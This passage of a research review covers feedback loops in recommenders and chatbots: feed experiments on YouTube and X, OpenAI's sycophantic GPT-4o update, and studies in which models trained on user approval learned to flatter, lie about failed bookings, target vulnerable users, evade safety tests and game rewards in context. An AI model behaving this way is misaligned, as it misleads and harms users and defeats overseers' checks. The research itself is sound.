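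The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. The share of liberal videos rose by 6 percentage points among liberals and fell by 12 among conservatives. Random clicking would have produced a difference of about 12 points, so the longer list of like-minded videos can account for the whole change. Opinions on the two policies hardly changed. The slant had a significant effect in only two groups, both in the same minimum-wage experiment. On a scale from 0 to 1, conservatives moved 0.03 to the right, and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05. In the fourth experiment, videos that grew more extreme had no more effect than videos that stayed equally extreme.

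A longer experiment on the social network X found clearer effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Nearly 5,000 people took part, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). Gauthier and colleagues found that users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more. These users also became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. The team detected no effect on which party people supported.

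Switching from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one had little effect. According to Nature Asia, people with the algorithmic feed were more likely to start following conservative activists. A chronological feed would keep showing those accounts, which may be why the effect lasted after the algorithm was turned off. This may also explain why earlier experiments that turned off the algorithm on Meta's platforms found no political effects.

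The X experiment shows that a feed can change its users in ways that persist after they stop using it, but not that training rewarded the change. Engagement rose, but this may be because the algorithm picked more engaging posts rather than because people's opinions changed.

The YouTube result is weaker evidence against slow drift than it may seem. Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects that take months or years, or effects on a small, susceptible group. They also measured opinions about policy, and a person's interest in political videos could double without changing her view of the minimum wage. In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, where initial interests lie between −1 and 1, showing an item five times can change interest in it by at most 0.05.

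Liu and colleagues point out that the median exposure in the comparable experiments they reviewed was 101 seconds, and that many of those experiments found effects on opinion. If recommendations were radicalising users in large numbers, 23 minutes of exposure should have been enough to show some effect. This is a reasonable argument against rapid, widespread radicalisation, but it does not address a gradual change in taste.

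### Two simulated years of retraining

Few long experiments are available, so researchers simulate the later rounds of the feedback loop. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) start from real records of Amazon purchases and Last.fm music listening. They simulate two more years, retraining each of eight recommenders every month, and vary how often users follow the recommendations, from never to always.

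At the end of the two years, users who followed recommendations more often generally spread their consumption more evenly over different items, especially on Last.fm. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), by the same group, had therefore concluded that the feedback loop broadens what individuals buy. The newer work also follows each simulation over time and finds that individual diversity falls from month to month in every case. Users who followed recommendations more often started with higher diversity, but theirs fell too.

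Diversity fell even among users who never followed a recommendation, so the recommender cannot be the only cause. When these simulated users choose for themselves, 40 percent of their options are items they have often consumed before and another 40 percent are items popular with everyone. The user model therefore contains its own feedback loop, and the simulation cannot show how much of the narrowing would occur among real people.

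Purchases across all users also became concentrated on fewer items, but this levelled off. How concentrated they became depended heavily on the recommender. With one recommender, inequality between Amazon items ended at 0.71 on a standard 0-to-1 index if users ignored the recommendations, and at 0.95 if they always followed them.

Remedies also need to be evaluated over the long term. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, screened 347 papers and found only 24 that tested a remedy through repeated retraining or on live users. They cite simulations in which a remedy worked at first but failed in later rounds.

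### Which preferences should count

Even perfect measurements would not determine which changes a recommender should avoid. Suppose someone with no interest in chess sees a few chess videos and a year later loves the game. This is a large shift from her initial preferences, and a system that minimised such shifts would have kept her from chess. Carroll and colleagues therefore call initial preferences a "very crude" baseline, and use them only alongside the other baseline.

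Their ideal is the preferences a user would develop if she could take in everything on offer and had full control over how her tastes changed. Nobody can observe that, so they substitute a random feed. But a random feed also influences users, because it reflects whatever the catalogue contains. In their simulation, it moved users towards the region opposite the one the long-horizon system favoured. Calling that movement "natural" does not show that the users would have endorsed it.

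Krueger and colleagues prefer not to use a baseline. They want to remove the incentive to change people's preferences, not add an incentive to preserve them, and they see no reason to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence. On this view, the new chess player is not a concern as long as training did not reward the system for changing her interests. Carroll and colleagues object that myopic systems can also shift users in undesirable ways. They cite Jiang and colleagues' model, in which users' interests become more and more extreme even though most of the systems only show people what they already like.

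Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, distinguishes what people do from what they prefer and what they value, and argues that clicks mostly record quick reactions. She proposes asking users directly, since surveys and structured questions could bring out what they want on reflection. The chess player could say whether she is glad of her new hobby, which can't be learned from her clicks. But she would be answering after the recommender had already changed her, and Lerman accepts that exposure to algorithms may reshape values as well. If the platform then trained on such answers, it would reward the system for changing them, a risk that Krueger and colleagues see wherever training uses human feedback.

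## Chatbots trained on their users' approval

Chatbot developers already train on human feedback of this kind. A chatbot runs on a language model, which first learns to predict text by training on a huge body of writing. Developers then train it on examples of good replies, and finally reward it for replies that score well on several measures, often including human ratings. If people give higher ratings to replies that agree with them, this training can produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. The best-documented public case is an update OpenAI made to ChatGPT in April 2025.

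### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing a new version of its model GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, including signals for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

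The checks before release did not catch the problem. The model did well on the standard tests, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who got the new version seemed to like it. Such tests also use thumbs ratings, along with side-by-side comparisons and usage patterns. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

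By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. It began a full rollback on 28 April, which took about a day. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and block a release over bad behaviour even when A/B results look good. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily.

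Approval therefore helped both to train the model and to clear it for release, so the release check shared a weakness with the training. A full loop would need later rounds, in which ratings of the more flattering model trained an even more flattering one, but OpenAI stopped after one update. It also blamed several changes in combination, including changes to memory and the use of fresher data, and did not say how much each contributed. The episode shows how a loop could start, but not how strong it would have been.

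### Many rounds with simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training, on feedback from simulated users. In each round, the latest version talked to users played by other language models, and the team trained it on the conversations that received a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. They continued until approval stopped rising.

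| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish, and even advise on carrying it out |
| Booking a trip | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | To claim success, ignore the failure or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users tried it |
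| Political questions | Agreement with the user | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original model had rarely behaved harmfully, but these behaviours appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. The same thing happened with several Gemma 2 models, the largest of which was more than three times the size of the Llama model.

In most of these settings, the model got better at exploiting a fixed weakness in how users gave ratings. The advice setting is closer to a recommender that shifts users' preferences, because the model's answer changed what the user did, which changed the later ratings. Williams and colleagues concede that this setting was unrealistic.

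The researchers then repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Even when only 2 percent would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it to them and to behave appropriately with everyone else. It identified those users from cues in their background, such as signs that they depended heavily on the chatbot.

The other 98 percent of users offer little protection if the model can tell them apart from the vulnerable 2 percent. Suppose that encouraging a harmful wish raises a vulnerable user's rating by g and lowers anyone else's by l. If the model treats everyone alike, encouragement raises its average rating only when 0.02g is more than 0.98l, so g must be over 49 times l. If it can tell the two groups apart, it can encourage only the vulnerable users, and its average rating rises whenever g is above zero.

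This kind of targeting is also hard to detect. When 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. When Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

One of the two remedies tried was to mix in ordinary safety examples, which made up as much as 75 percent of the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, but it improved the test scores, so the model looked safer than it was.

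The other safeguard was to have a second model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped. But in the booking setting, the model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to steer users away from making them, which is harder to spot. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed much of the clearly harmful material, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained.

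The model was small even for 2024, and today's models are far more capable. That could help them recognise harmful requests, but Williams and colleagues expected stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective. The experiments show what training does with ratings from simulated users designed to be exploitable. The larger uncertainty is how often real people give such ratings.

### A loop without training

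A language model can also enter a loop without further training. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that posts on Twitter to increase engagement. The model retrieves its earlier posts and makes them more controversial, which increases both engagement and toxicity. "In-context" refers to the text the model can use as it works, which here includes its own past output.

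Pan and colleagues study two versions of this process. In "output-refinement" the model repeatedly revises its output, and in "policy-refinement" it changes its approach to the task. They warn that tests on a fixed set of questions miss both, because the model's answer to one question has no effect on the next. Testing a single post might reveal no problem, even if the tenth post in a series would be toxic.

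Removing thumbs ratings from training would not prevent this loop. Clearing the model's memory might not either, because it could still find the old posts on the platform.

### Where sycophancy comes from

Researchers disagree about how much of the sycophancy in today's models comes from training on human preferences. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) could amplify it. In RLHF, a "reward model" learns to predict people's ratings and then scores the chatbot's replies. In an idealised version, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's reward and β is how strongly the training optimises reward, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

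Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake 30 percent of the time, and agreeing replies always earn one point more than corrections. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by about 2.7, so the model then agrees 54 percent of the time. If corrections earned the extra point instead, agreement would fall to 14 percent. If agreement earned the extra point but started at only 1 percent, it would rise to 2.7 percent.

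If the developer repeated this training on each new model with the same reward, the odds of agreement would grow by the same factor every round, and agreement would reach 90 percent after three rounds. This steady push would become self-reinforcing only if the reward for agreement also grew, for instance because users got used to agreement and rated corrections more harshly.

To see which replies real reward models score higher, Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply. For each one they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Agreement earned the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. When they generated several replies and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the rest.

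The human ratings behind such rewards favour agreement only weakly. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three public collections of ratings. In the one with the largest difference, the preferred reply was the more agreeable of the two 35.5 percent of the time and the less agreeable 24.9 percent. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right.

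There were exceptions. For false claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was 23.4 percentage points in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots, but −2.3 points in a collection designed to capture diverse values across five countries. Thumbs ratings in ChatGPT probably resemble the Chatbot Arena votes more, since both come from people judging replies to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues suspect that these people favour agreement more than independent raters do because they hold the mistaken beliefs in their questions, but they did not test this.

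Other evidence points to earlier stages of training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used three tests to measure sycophancy at each stage in three small open models. After training on example replies but before preference training, every score was already at least 92 percent of its level after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy. But they acknowledge that many of the example replies were written by larger models that had already had preference training. Human approval may therefore have shaped the examples.

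Some of the disagreement arises because "sycophancy" covers different behaviours, as Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) show in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They tested 13 versions of models from five families. Models that had only learned to predict text already leaned towards an answer suggested in the question, and more so if it came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. But they mostly kept a correct answer when the user objected, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". Every version with further training gave up correct answers more often. In one family, this peaked after training on example replies and fell with preference training, while in another it rose at every stage.

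Preference training is therefore probably not the only source of sycophancy, but it can amplify sycophancy that comes from earlier stages of training. None of these four studies followed a model through repeated training on ratings from its own users, so they do not show what would have happened if OpenAI had continued.

Replacing human raters with an AI judge does not necessarily help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with judges that favored values such as supportiveness or social harmony, and compared it with versions whose judges favored the opposite. The gap in inappropriate agreement grew from 0.34 percentage points after 10 training steps to 2.95 after 1,000. The researchers had chosen values likely to have this effect. Among 20 values chosen at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

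They found a larger effect without any training when they put a one-paragraph profile of the user before a question. Inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points on average across 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. OpenAI also reported that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse.

### Chatbots that follow their audiences

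Ratings come from whoever uses a product, so chatbots with different audiences may learn different things. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, describe a possible loop in which people with different politics choose different chatbots, their feedback makes the chatbots diverge, and the growing differences affect who chooses which chatbot next.

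An earlier experiment with 1,884 Americans provides some evidence for the first step. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when participants earned money for accurate answers.

Törnberg and colleagues tested the second step by training pairs of identical open models on simulated ratings based on opinion surveys. One copy's audience was 90 percent Democratic and the other's was 90 percent Republican. They asked both copies 160 new questions on which the parties differ sharply. The copies chose different answers to 12, 21 or 41 percent of the questions, depending on the model. On average, the differences matched those between the parties in every run. The team did not compare two copies trained on the same audience, so some of the disagreement may be random. Less intensive training reduced the disagreement to between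 3 and 4 percent in the two models they tried.

In a simulation of the whole loop, 5,000 users chose among four chatbots that learned from their own audiences. The initial differences between the chatbots grew only if users cared enough about political fit and the chatbots responded strongly enough to feedback, relative to a pull towards a shared baseline. Similarly, one ad's lead over another grows only when the loop strength is above one. Chatbots that started slightly to the left or right of the others usually stayed there as the gaps widened.

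Pooling feedback from all users largely prevented this. In a separate test on a very small model, it cut the disagreement between the two copies from 31.9 to 3.8 percent. One company could pool feedback across its own products, but pooling across companies would require competitors to cooperate. Someone would also have to decide how much weight to give each group's preferences.

The 90–10 split was a deliberately extreme test. The third step is also untested, since nobody has shown that differences like these would make users switch chatbots.

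### What long use does to users

A chatbot could also change the people who rate it, as a recommender can. Experiments on political persuasion give some idea of how easily this happens. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

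Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, or 21 points. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, also found large one-off effects. In their survey experiments with 19,145 people, leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Velez and colleagues argue that such experiments probably overstate the danger, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into a persuasive conversation.

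Unlike a sycophantic chatbot, however, the covert chatbot argued against its users. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* tested whether AI could move people's views in either direction. Conversations with an AI reduced people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days, but there was no sign that an AI instructed to strengthen those views did so. But Yang and colleagues cite research in which sycophantic models made attitudes more extreme and people more overconfident. It is therefore unclear whether agreement entrenches political views, and these experiments provide little evidence about the deeply personal advice that OpenAI said people had begun to seek from ChatGPT.

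Users can also come to depend on a chatbot without changing their opinions. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models reliance as the share of a person's behaviour that follows an AI's advice:

next reliance = (1 − f) × reliance + c × (1 − reliance).

Here c is how much the AI's messages build reliance, and f is how quickly reliance fades. With c = 0.1 and f = 0.05, reliance settles at c/(c + f), or two-thirds. If the messages stop building reliance, reliance fades to zero.

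Oberman then asks when an AI rewarded for approval in each round would choose to build reliance. Doing so gives up some approval early to gain more later, so it is worthwhile only if the relationship lasts long enough. In one worked example, the best strategy never builds reliance in sessions of 15 rounds but does in sessions of 16. Resetting the AI's memory often enough removes the incentive.

This result is theoretical and assumes that people either follow the advice or do what they would have done anyway. Still, it suggests a problem with OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The plan would discourage flattery that users later regret, but it could also reward a chatbot for making its users more dependent on it.
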